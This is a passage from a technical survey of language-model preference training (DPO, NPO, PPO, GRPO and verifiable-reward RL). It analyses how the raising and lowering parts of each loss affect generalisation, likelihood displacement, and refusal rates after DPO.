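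| Method | Prompts for the endpoints | Raising part | Lowering part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | HH-RLHF | Towards, then away | Away, then towards |
| On-policy DPO | HH-RLHF | Towards, then away | Away, then towards |
| PPO | HH-RLHF | Towards | Away |
| GRPO | Held-out prompts from each task | Towards | Away |
| On-policy distillation | Held-out and training prompts | Towards, then away | Towards |
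| NPO | Rephrased training prompts | None | Towards |

The last row is a method with only a negative gradient. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to forget particular answers, using a loss much like the rejected half of DPO:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

NPO multiplies the gradient that lowers an answer's probability by a weight of 2σ(β log(π/π_ref)), which starts at 1. With β = 0.1, the weight is about 0.24 once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 20 nats and 0.013 after a fall of 50. NPO therefore almost stops lowering the probability of an answer that is already improbable, which DPO's weight does not guarantee.

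Wang and colleagues trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to forget 200 examples in 70 updates. For the larger model, the lowering part of the loss scored positive at every checkpoint they probed. This is unsurprising, because nothing else in the loss could have produced the final answers. The drift of the cosine similarity towards zero is more informative, since it suggests that lowering alone may stop giving the model a steady direction if training continues. The test prompts were rewordings of the training questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar prompts.

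### Changing the balance during training

The DPO results suggested a schedule that starts with raising and moves to lowering. Wang and colleagues call it controlled DPO, or cDPO:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,L^+_{\text{DPO}} + 2\lambda_t\,L^-_{\text{DPO}}$$

L⁺ is the raising part of the loss and L⁻ is the lowering part. λ is 0 until step t₁, then rises linearly to 1 at step t₂. For Qwen, the chosen schedule had t₁ = 100 and t₂ = 200. Up to step 100, the model trains only on the raising part, at twice its normal strength. At step 125, the raising part has 1.5 times its normal strength and the lowering part has half. The loss matches standard DPO at step 150, and from step 200 only the lowering part remains.

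The team chose schedules and checkpoints by their win rates on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, then measured win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval. On Pythia, Qwen and Llama, several schedules besides the chosen ones also beat standard DPO. For two of the models the results were:

| Model | Standard DPO, win rate | Other cDPO schedules, win rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
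| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.14% | 83.56–87.91% | 11.4–15.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 67.10% | 69.54–77.52% | 2.4–10.4 |

Each win rate is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, and the error bars show one standard deviation across those runs. The bars do not include uncertainty from the choice of test questions. With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, that uncertainty gives a win rate near 67 per cent a standard error of about 1.7 points. This could explain the smallest gain on Llama, but the gains on Qwen are far too large for that. The win rates also have no correction for length, so longer answers could account for some of the improvement.

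These gains seem to conflict with the removal experiment, in which training Pythia without the lowering part for 3,000 steps reduced its win rate. The schedule the team chose for Pythia also omits the lowering part for the first 2,500 steps. The doubled strength of the raising part may compensate, or later training may make up for the early loss in win rate. Either way, a model does not seem to need a negative gradient from the start.

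Lowering the probability of rejected outputs too much late in training hurt performance. In an earlier version of the study, Pythia's performance fell notably under two of three schedules once this lowering dominated. Choosing the best checkpoint avoids some of this damage.

All the schedules move from raising to lowering, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit comes from that order or from changing the two strengths at all. A schedule that moves from lowering to raising, with the same total strength for each half, would test this.

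For PPO, the team periodically weakened the negative gradient. Several schedules improved on standard PPO for all three models, but the chosen settings differed widely. The Qwen setting weakened the gradient by 1 per cent in about half the updates, while the Llama setting weakened it by roughly 59 to 95 per cent in four of every ten. A change as small as Qwen's seems unlikely to alter exploration noticeably, and a gain there may owe more to ordinary variation between runs and to choosing the best of several settings. For GRPO, the best setting on the retail task strengthened the negative gradient as more groups of answers succeeded. The results therefore give no general rule for how strong a negative gradient should be.

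### From a pull on unseen prompts to better generalisation

The pull in DPO's late phase is the most direct evidence so far that the negative gradient has a distinct effect on unfamiliar prompts. Endpoint probing can't establish that this effect helps the model generalise, because the endpoints are the final model's own answers, whether good or bad.

Suppose someone swapped the labels on every UltraFeedback pair, so that DPO raised the worse output and lowered the better one. The final model would presumably give worse answers, and the probe would still use those answers as its endpoints. A positive score for the negative part of the gradient would mean that it helped make the model worse. Wang and colleagues accept that the endpoints need not be the best answers and that alignment with the endpoints does not determine performance. They claim only that the negative part may contribute to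 generalisation.

Squeezing is a less favourable explanation of the late pull. Late in training, a checkpoint resembles the final model, so its likeliest answers tend to be close to the final model's answers. Squeezing would favour those likeliest answers whether or not they are good. Squeezing does not explain why the pull was unclear on familiar prompts. The final answers to those prompts may have more in common with the rejected outputs in the training data, so that making the rejected outputs less likely also makes the final answers less likely, but the experiments do not test this.

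The shift in prompts is also modest, since UltraFeedback and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF both consist largely of ordinary requests to a general assistant. An effect that appears on one and not the other may not extend to a larger shift, such as from harmless questions to harmful requests or from chat to legal contracts. The win rates on AlpacaEval have the same limitation. They also don't measure a generalisation gap, which would require comparing familiar and unfamiliar prompts after removing the part of the loss that lowers the probability of rejected outputs.

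HH-RLHF could provide a better test, because people have compared replies to its prompts. The test would measure whether each half of the DPO loss widens the margin between the better and worse replies. A positive score would then mean that the model had moved towards human preferences on unfamiliar prompts, not just towards whatever it ended up writing.

### What the generalisation bounds assume

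Theorists have also derived mathematical limits on how badly preference-trained models can do on new prompts. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, count an unseen pair as correct if DPO has increased the model's margin for the better answer relative to the reference model. Their main analysis uses answers of one token and trains only the last layer. Write r̃ for the margin on an unseen prompt x̃, with answers ỹ⁺ and ỹ⁻, and rᵢ for the margin on training pair i. The unseen margin then changes at a rate proportional to

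$$\frac{d\tilde r}{dt} \propto \sum_i \sigma(-r_i)\,\big[(\tilde y^+ - \tilde y^-)\cdot(y_i^+ - y_i^-)\big]\,\big[g(\tilde x)\cdot g(x_i)\big]$$

Here g(x) is the model's internal representation of a prompt, and each y is a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of its token. The last bracket is large when the model represents the two prompts similarly. The bracket before it equals 2 if both prompts have the same preferred and rejected tokens, 0 if they have none in common, and −2 if the preferences are reversed. So when the model represents the two prompts similarly, the training pair helps the unseen prompt if the same answer is right for both and harms it if the right answers are opposite.

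To get from this formula to a bound, Im and Li assume that prompts fall into tight clusters around K concepts, whose directions in the model's representation are at right angles to each other. All prompts in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected answers, and the test prompts come from the same clusters as the training prompts. With Q training examples per cluster and some further conditions, the error rate is, with high probability, at most

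$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

Even with a single concept, this expression falls below 1 only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion. It simplifies a tighter bound and is more useful for showing what makes generalisation easier than for predicting an error rate. The paper also reports finetuning all the parameters of a Llama 2 model to answer yes or no about whether it would make statements typical of various personas. Margins on both training and test statements grew more slowly when the data mixed more personas, as the theory predicts.

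The preferred and rejected answers enter the formula only as a difference, so the bound does not isolate the negative gradient. Im and Li do not separate the two effects, but the softmax arithmetic allows it. When an unseen prompt has the same two answers as a training prompt, the 2 in the bracket splits into 1 + p⁺ − p⁻ from lowering the rejected answer and 1 − p⁺ + p⁻ from raising the preferred one, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers on the training prompt. When p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, lowering contributes 1.8 and raising 0.2. In this simplified setting, then, lowering the rejected answer accounts for most of the late change on unseen prompts too. But when yes and no are the only possible answers, as in Feng and Yang's experiment, SFT pushes in the same direction and differs only in slowing down sooner.

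Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study the RLHF objective, assuming that the true reward is known and is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer. Their main condition, feature coverage, requires the features in the training data to account for nearly all the features of any other prompt and answer, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n for n training prompts. Under these assumptions, the gap between the learned model and the best possible one shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it. If training uses gradient ascent for T steps, the bound on this gap has an extra term that shrinks as T^(−1/4). The authors checked these rates in simulations, not with language models.

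The feature coverage assumption excludes much of the difficulty with unfamiliar prompts, since a prompt may be unfamiliar precisely because the training data lack its features. The analysis also averages over training and test prompts from the same distribution.

Li and colleagues' result also does not isolate the effect of lowering the probability of rejected outputs. They use no preference pairs, and their gradient is an exact average over all possible answers. As with REINFORCE, which answers are raised and which are lowered therefore depends on which reward counts as zero, and their bound would be the same whichever reward that was.

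## When pushing down rejected outputs lowers the preferred ones too

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement for a whole training set D. It has occurred if the loss has fallen and the preferred outputs are, on average, less likely than before training:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

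When the preferred outputs lose probability, other outputs must gain it. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the outputs that gain are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Displacement is defined only by what happens to the outputs in the data, so it doesn't by itself show that a model has become worse.

### One prompt and one-token answers

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large training sets, long outputs or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement requires any of these. They used the Persona dataset, in which each prompt contains a statement and the model answers with one token indicating whether it agrees. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during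 training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
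| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell almost to zero, but the displacement was benign because the tokens that gained probability differed from "Yes" only in capitalisation or a leading space. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", much of the probability went to "Yes", which reverses the answer. The catastrophic cases in the table all come from pairs with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues found similar results without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

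### Why shared parameters matter

If every output had its own logit, displacement could not happen. A DPO step of size η would raise the preferred output's logit by η, lower the rejected one's by η and leave the rest alone. The preferred output's log-probability would then change by about

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big[1 - \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \pi(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

which is never negative. Lowering the rejected output can squeeze probability out of the preferred one, but the raising half of the update always makes up for it. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for a linear model with a fixed internal representation, the setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed. Squeezing alone therefore can't explain displacement.

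A language model computes its logits from shared parts. It turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token k in the vocabulary has a vector W_k, and its logit is the inner product of W_k and h. To widen the gap between two tokens, training moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, where W₊ and W₋ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Moving h changes every token's logit:

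$$\Delta z_k = \eta \; W_k \cdot (W_+ - W_-)$$

Suppose a model has only three tokens, and the first number in each vector measures how negative the token's meaning is. "No" is preferred to "Never", so h moves in the direction (−2, 2). With η = 1/8, the result is:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (4, 2) | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
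| Never | (6, 0) | −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−4, 2) | +1.5 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

"No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now 46 times as likely, so the loss has improved. But "Never" is the more negative of the two, so moving away from it also means moving away from "No" and towards "Yes". Training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes "No" back up. If h starts at (0.27, 1.68), which gives the starting probabilities above, the full step leaves "No" at 0.63, still well below 0.85.

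In Razin and colleagues' general result, the preferred token's probability also tends to fall faster when its vector is more closely aligned with the rejected token's, and when tokens that already have high probability are aligned with W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Directions in the space of token vectors often correspond to meanings, so subtracting a near-synonym can leave a direction that has little to do with the preferred token. This helps explain how probability can shift to an opposite answer. The analysis simplifies by treating each hidden embedding as a free parameter, ignoring the network that computes it.

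Pairs on other prompts can add to the fall. For one-token answers, another pair affects the preferred token on prompt x in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' embeddings and a coefficient. If the two pairs have different preferred tokens, and the preferred token for x is not the other pair's rejected one, the coefficient is

$$\pi(\tilde y^- \mid x) - \pi(\tilde y^+ \mid x)$$

where ỹ⁺ and ỹ⁻ are the other pair's tokens. Suppose the preferred answer to x is "Yes", and another pair prefers "Sure" to "No". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.30 on x and "No" 0.05, the coefficient is −0.25. Training on the other pair then lowers "Yes" on x whenever the two embeddings have a positive inner product, even though the two preferences agree.

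### Measuring how similar two outputs are

With longer outputs, the hidden embeddings at each token position also matter. Let S₊ be the sum of the embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred output, and S₋ the same sum for the rejected output. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES} = S_+ \cdot S_- - \lVert S_+ \rVert^2$$

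The first term estimates how much lowering the rejected output's probability also lowers the preferred output's, and the second estimates how much training on the preferred output raises its own probability. In the exact theory, each pair of positions has its own coefficient. Most of these coefficients were positive in real models, so the score sets them all to one.

To test the score, the team used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and took five sets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained a separate model on each set with DPO. The preferred outputs' log-likelihood fell more with higher scores and rose with the lowest scores. Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement: edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and a comparison of only the two outputs' final embeddings.

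The score depends partly on the lengths of the outputs. Suppose every embedding is the same unit vector, the preferred output has 10 tokens and the rejected one has 30. The score is then 300 − 100 = 200. If the lengths are swapped, it is 300 − 900 = −600, although the outputs are just as similar. In practice, the pairs with high scores often had longer rejected outputs. For filtering data, Razin and colleagues therefore divide the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the preferred length, which makes the score zero in both cases.

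### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same team then tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, sampled two answers per prompt from the model being trained and used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above non-refusals, and used a separate reward model to choose between the answers when both had the same label. They used 85 per cent of the data for DPO and the rest for testing.

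| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the test prompts showed similar drops. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall, because nothing in the training data rewarded the models for being helpful. Both models already refused most requests, and for over 70 per cent of prompts both answers in the pair were refusals. In most of its updates, DPO therefore pushed one refusal away from another, much as it had pushed "No" away from "Never".

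The analogy is incomplete, however. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. Displacement occurred again, and refusals fell about as much as with the full dataset. If probability always moved to outputs of opposite meaning, lowering the probability of two harmful answers should have produced more refusals. Training the model to prefer one harmful answer over another may have made it more likely to comply in general, even as the preferred answer became less likely. They say that, outside simple settings, it is hard to describe which outputs will gain probability.

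In Janiak and colleagues' safety data, by contrast, each pair had one safe and one unsafe answer, and DPO made their model refuse far more harmful requests. Their starting model rarely refused anything, so the two experiments differ in more than how similar the paired answers were. They still show that DPO can strengthen or weaken refusals, depending on the model and the training pairs.

### Collapse, suppression and dispersion

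Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three stages in which DPO can go wrong:

- The rejected output's likelihood drops drastically, much faster than the preferred output's rises.
- Training degrades into suppressing rejected outputs and loses its ability to improve preferred ones.
- Probability disperses to outputs that appear in neither half of the data.

Yan and colleagues demonstrated the stages with a small network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the preference data. Each of the first eight started with a probability of 0.12, and the other two had about 0.04 between them. During DPO, the preferred responses first became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later the preferred responses also became less likely, and the two unseen responses gained probability.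 Yan and colleagues say that the toy model exaggerates the effect. The network was trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas developers often run DPO for only one.

One paper attributes the collapse to an imbalance between the gradients for preferred and rejected outputs, measured in probabilities, but its own calculation for single tokens puts the two gradients on the same scale in logits. Its other suggestion is more convincing. Preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt share many words and patterns, so pushing down the rejected answer also pushes down the preferred one.

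The toy model also suggested that rejected outputs from the model itself would do less damage, because their probability starts high and takes longer to collapse. Yan and colleagues tested this on mathematics with two Baichuan2 models, of 13 and 33 billion parameters. The training prompts came from the MATH dataset. The 33B model generated the "own" answers in the table, including those used to train the 13B model. Other preferred answers were the dataset's solutions, and other rejected answers came from a weaker Qwen model. SuperCLUE-Math, used only for testing, provided unfamiliar problems. The test scores are percentage-point changes in the share of answers that GPT-4 rated fully correct.

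| Preferred / rejected answers | Preferred, nats per token (33B) | Rejected, nats per token (33B) | MATH (33B) | SuperCLUE (33B) | SuperCLUE (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own / own | −0.003 | −0.004 | +4.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| Dataset / own | +0.158 | −0.073 | +3.5 | −7.3 | +1.6 |
| Own / Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | +2.5 | −4.7 | −5.1 |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | +2.9 | +0.7 | −6.8 |

When DPO trained the 33B model to prefer the dataset's solutions over its own answers, the model improved on familiar problems but lost 7.3 points on unfamiliar ones. DPO can therefore widen the generalisation gap even while it improves scores on prompts like those in training.

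In the setting with the 7.3-point loss, the preferred answers became considerably more likely, so displacement in Razin and colleagues' sense does not account for the loss. The preferred answers became less likely only when both answers came from the model itself, which was the best setting overall. A smaller fall in the rejected answers' likelihood accompanied the best result, as Yan and colleagues predicted, but the size of the fall does not match how the other settings rank. The rejected answers' likelihood fell by nearly the same amount in the second and fourth rows, where the 33B model's SuperCLUE scores changed by −7.3 and +0.7 points.

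### When displacement matters on new prompts

Displacement also occurs on prompts outside the training set. Yang and colleagues found that DPO made both preferred and rejected outputs less likely on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. These prompts resemble the training prompts, so the finding doesn't show whether the same happens on an unfamiliar distribution. Yang and colleagues argue that this fall in likelihood can harm generalisation, and they reduced the fall by weakening the rejected term with the factor f described earlier.

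On held-out preferred answers, perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token) was 19.0 after ordinary DPO and 4.5 with f = 0.95. The typical probability of a token in a preferred answer was therefore about 0.05 after ordinary DPO and 0.22 with f = 0.95. Over a 100-token answer, the difference in log-likelihood is about 145 nats.

DPO had made the preferred answers in the data far less likely, but this had little effect on the quality of the answers the models wrote. At f = 0.95, Llama scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, slightly below its 6.51 with ordinary DPO, and Qwen scored 6.88 in both cases.

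This is plausible for open-ended requests, which have many good answers. DPO can make one good answer very unlikely and still leave the model with others, as it did for Tajwar and colleagues' Pythia model. Mathematics problems have far fewer good answers, and Razin and colleagues observe that almost any displacement is catastrophic when only a few answers are correct.

How a model behaves on an unfamiliar prompt depends on which behaviour becomes more likely as the preferred one becomes less likely. A shift from one polite phrasing to another is unlikely to do much harm elsewhere, but a model that has shifted from refusing harmful requests to complying with them may also comply with new kinds. Measuring the likelihood of preferred outputs can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher would have to sample answers to the new prompts and check what has replaced the preferred behaviour.

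### Adding an SFT term

A common remedy adds an SFT loss on the preferred output, with a weight γ:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

The extra term keeps raising the probability of the preferred output after DPO's own weight w has shrunk. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, w falls from 0.05 to 0.012. If γ is 0.05, the push raising the preferred output is twice as strong as the push lowering the rejected one at the start, and about five times as strong later. Training therefore gradually shifts from DPO towards SFT, which imitates the preferred texts, including their weaknesses.

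In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data increased refusals more. Yan and colleagues propose the same term for theoretical reasons and report promising results in their toy model.

Evidence from other benchmarks is indirect, because methods with an SFT term usually change something else as well. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, compared DPO with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which adds an SFT term but also removes the reference model. After training on UltraFeedback, the models had these length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0:

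| Starting model | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 22.6% | 13.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 24.3% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9% | 38.1% |

CPO scored lower than DPO in every length-controlled comparison, but without length control it beat DPO for two of the four models. Removing the reference model could explain some of the difference. The closest evidence on shifted prompts is Janiak and colleagues' weak result for ORPO, which also has an SFT term and no reference model. However, ORPO's higher learning rate could also explain that result. It therefore remains unclear how much the SFT term hurts performance on unfamiliar prompts.

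### Weakening the push on the rejected output

Yan and colleagues' version of this remedy, Flex-DPO, gives the two outputs separate values of β:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta^+ \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta^- \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the same loss as DPO-Shift with f = β⁻/β⁺, so two teams tested the same remedy on different models and tasks. With β⁺ = 0.1 and β⁻ = 0.08 (f = 0.8), the 33B Baichuan2 model scored 30.1 per cent on MATH and 81.2 on SuperCLUE, against 29.9 and 80.2 for ordinary DPO. SuperCLUE tests the model on shifted prompts, but a one-point gain on its 1,072 problems is about 11 answers and could easily be chance.

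Yang and colleagues' MT-Bench scores show what happens when the factor becomes too small. SFT alone gave 5.64 for Llama and 5.88 for Qwen.

| Factor f | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.65 | 6.31 | 6.49 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

With f at 0.8 and 0.9, Llama gained about 0.2 points and Qwen gained nothing. At 0.5, both models lost a large part of DPO's improvement over SFT. The remedy also reduces the margin between the two outputs. When f was raised to just 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

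Yan and colleagues saw a similar peak when they trained a model to write Chinese poems with strict rules for line length, rhyme and tone. Scores rose as β⁻ fell to about 0.08, then declined as it fell further. They conjecture that a very small β⁻ makes DPO behave like SFT and lose some of its ability to generalise. This would suggest that the negative gradient contributes to generalisation, but the poem test used the kind of task the model had trained on. They also report that on mathematics, even β⁻ = 0.01 could beat ordinary DPO.

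Yang and colleagues also compared answers to questions from Capybara, a dataset they call out-of-distribution for models trained on UltraFeedback. They report that values of f fairly close to 1 consistently beat DPO in direct comparisons. They gave the judge a reference answer from the dataset, and it favoured responses closer to that answer in meaning, which gives an advantage to a method designed to keep such answers likely.

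### Filtering out similar pairs

Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement and leaves the loss unchanged. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of their refusal data with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on this subset raised refusal rates instead of lowering them, and raised them more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

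Training on less data could explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not a rise. Filtering kept the low-scoring pairs, which were more likely to contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. The benefit may therefore come partly from clearer examples of refusing, as well as from less displacement. Training on human-labelled answers from a varied group of models also avoided displacement, without any filtering.

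Filtering discards at least 85 per cent of the training pairs, including near-misses that may teach a model fine distinctions. Razin and colleagues ran their refusal experiments only on SORRY-Bench prompts, so they did not test whether the gain from filtering holds on a different distribution. They also leave open whether filtering helps with ordinary instructions.

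## Training on wrong answers in reasoning tasks

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, whereas judges may disagree about which of two chat replies is better. Researchers can use these checks to sort a model's answers into right and wrong automatically, train on one group alone and measure the effect. Training against such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and developers use it to build reasoning models.

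### How a right-or-wrong reward splits in two

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, give every answer a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Let P(x) be the total probability that the model gives to right answers to problem x. The loss then splits into two halves:

$$L_{\text{raise}} = -P(x), \qquad L_{\text{lower}} = 1 - P(x)$$

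The first half makes right answers more likely, and the second makes wrong answers less likely. Zhu and colleagues call these halves positive and negative sample reinforcement.

The two halves differ only by a constant, so their exact gradients are identical, and if training could average over every possible answer, learning from right answers alone would change the model in the same way as learning from wrong answers alone. This follows from the property of REINFORCE described earlier, that the choice of zero point for the rewards changes only the noise. Any difference in practice must come from limited sampling or from details of the algorithm. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems at a time and updated the model in batches of 256, so the later updates used answers from a slightly outdated model. They also averaged the loss over the tokens of each answer, which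 the exact formula does not do.

### Training on one half alone

Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. To estimate it, they draw n answers per problem, count the c right ones and average this quantity over problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50 per cent for every k. A model that solves each problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10 per cent, a pass@16 of about 81 per cent and a pass@64 of 99.9 per cent. Pass@1 measures how reliable a single answer is, while pass@k at large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

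The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset and tested it on MATH's test problems and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The table gives percentages for one attempt and for 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 | AMC, k = 1 | AMC, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
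| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both, right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO and GRPO, although no update directly raised the probability of a right answer. Training on right answers alone did almost as well on pass@1 but fell below the untrained model on pass@k from k = 4 onwards.

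On MATH, the model trained on wrong answers solved the same share of problems within 256 attempts (pass@256) as the untrained one, but it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was higher, at 53.3 per cent compared with 46.7, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is two problems. The loss from training on right answers alone is better supported, because it appears on all three test sets.

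The last row shows Weighted-REINFORCE, the team's method, which multiplies the reward for right answers by 0.1. If the averages were exact, this would change the size of the update but not its direction, so its advantage over ordinary REINFORCE would also have to come from sampling noise or the details of training.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same comparison on Qwen3-4B, which can write out long reasoning before it answers. They switched this "thinking mode" off for training and testing. Training on wrong answers alone raised pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent the model scores with thinking switched on. GRPO reached 93.9 per cent, and training on right answers alone did not improve the model. The model clearly had the ability before training, which may explain why making wrong answers less likely was enough to bring it out.

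The comparison with PPO and GRPO is less controlled than the one between the two halves. The team used a small KL penalty for PPO and GRPO but none for the one-sided runs, which performed better without it. The one-sided runs also learned from fewer answers per batch.

### Why lowering wrong answers keeps alternatives alive

The earlier example with four outputs shows how sampling separates two halves that agree on average. Suppose that B and C are right and A and D are wrong, with the same starting probabilities as before. Each possible draw changes the odds of B against C by a different amount:

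| Answer drawn | Chance | Update | Change in the log-odds of B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.60 | Lower A | +0.15 |
| B (right) | 0.25 | Raise B | +0.85 |
| C (right) | 0.10 | Raise C | −1.15 |
| D (wrong) | 0.05 | Lower D | +0.15 |

Raising and lowering both produce a change of about 0.10 on average. But raising causes large swings in opposite directions, while lowering makes the same small change every time. After a swing towards B, the model draws B more often and training raises it again, so C can disappear by chance even though it is right.

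Once the model has stopped making mistakes and only the right answers B and C are left, updates that raise the probability of right answers keep moving probability between them. Updates that lower the probability of wrong answers stop, because there are none left. Zhu and colleagues regard this stopping point as a safeguard against overfitting. On held-out problems, the model trained on wrong answers kept nearly all of its original entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Training on right answers alone reduced entropy quickly, and PPO and GRPO fell in between.

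Training that lowers the probability of a wrong answer has little effect on much of the ordinary language in it, because a common grammatical word with a probability of 0.99 is lowered very little. Since this training favours alternatives that are already likely, Zhu and colleagues conclude that it refines a model's existing knowledge and does not teach it new behaviour. It should therefore work best on models that already give good answers a fair probability, such as the Qwen models they used.

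Fresh sampling also limits the squeezing effect, which is strongest when training lowers the probability of an already improbable output. The model seldom draws such an answer, so training seldom lowers its probability. In the example, draws of A push its logit by an average of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, while draws of D push its logit by an average of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. By contrast, training on a stored rejected output pushes it down however improbable it has become.

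The results of *BAPO* (2025), a study of training on stale samples, fit this account. When the researchers loosened a limit so that the update included more low-probability tokens with negative advantages, performance dropped and entropy fell faster. Lowering the probability of tokens therefore doesn't always preserve variety, and can reduce it when those tokens are already improbable.

Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined noticeably when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of steps. Weighted-REINFORCE did not have this problem, so even a weak push towards right answers seems to stabilise long training.

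### Giving credit to individual steps

An earlier study also found large benefits from wrong answers, but only when training identified where each answer went wrong. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new mathematics problems with solutions. They finetuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on this data, then tested the models on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

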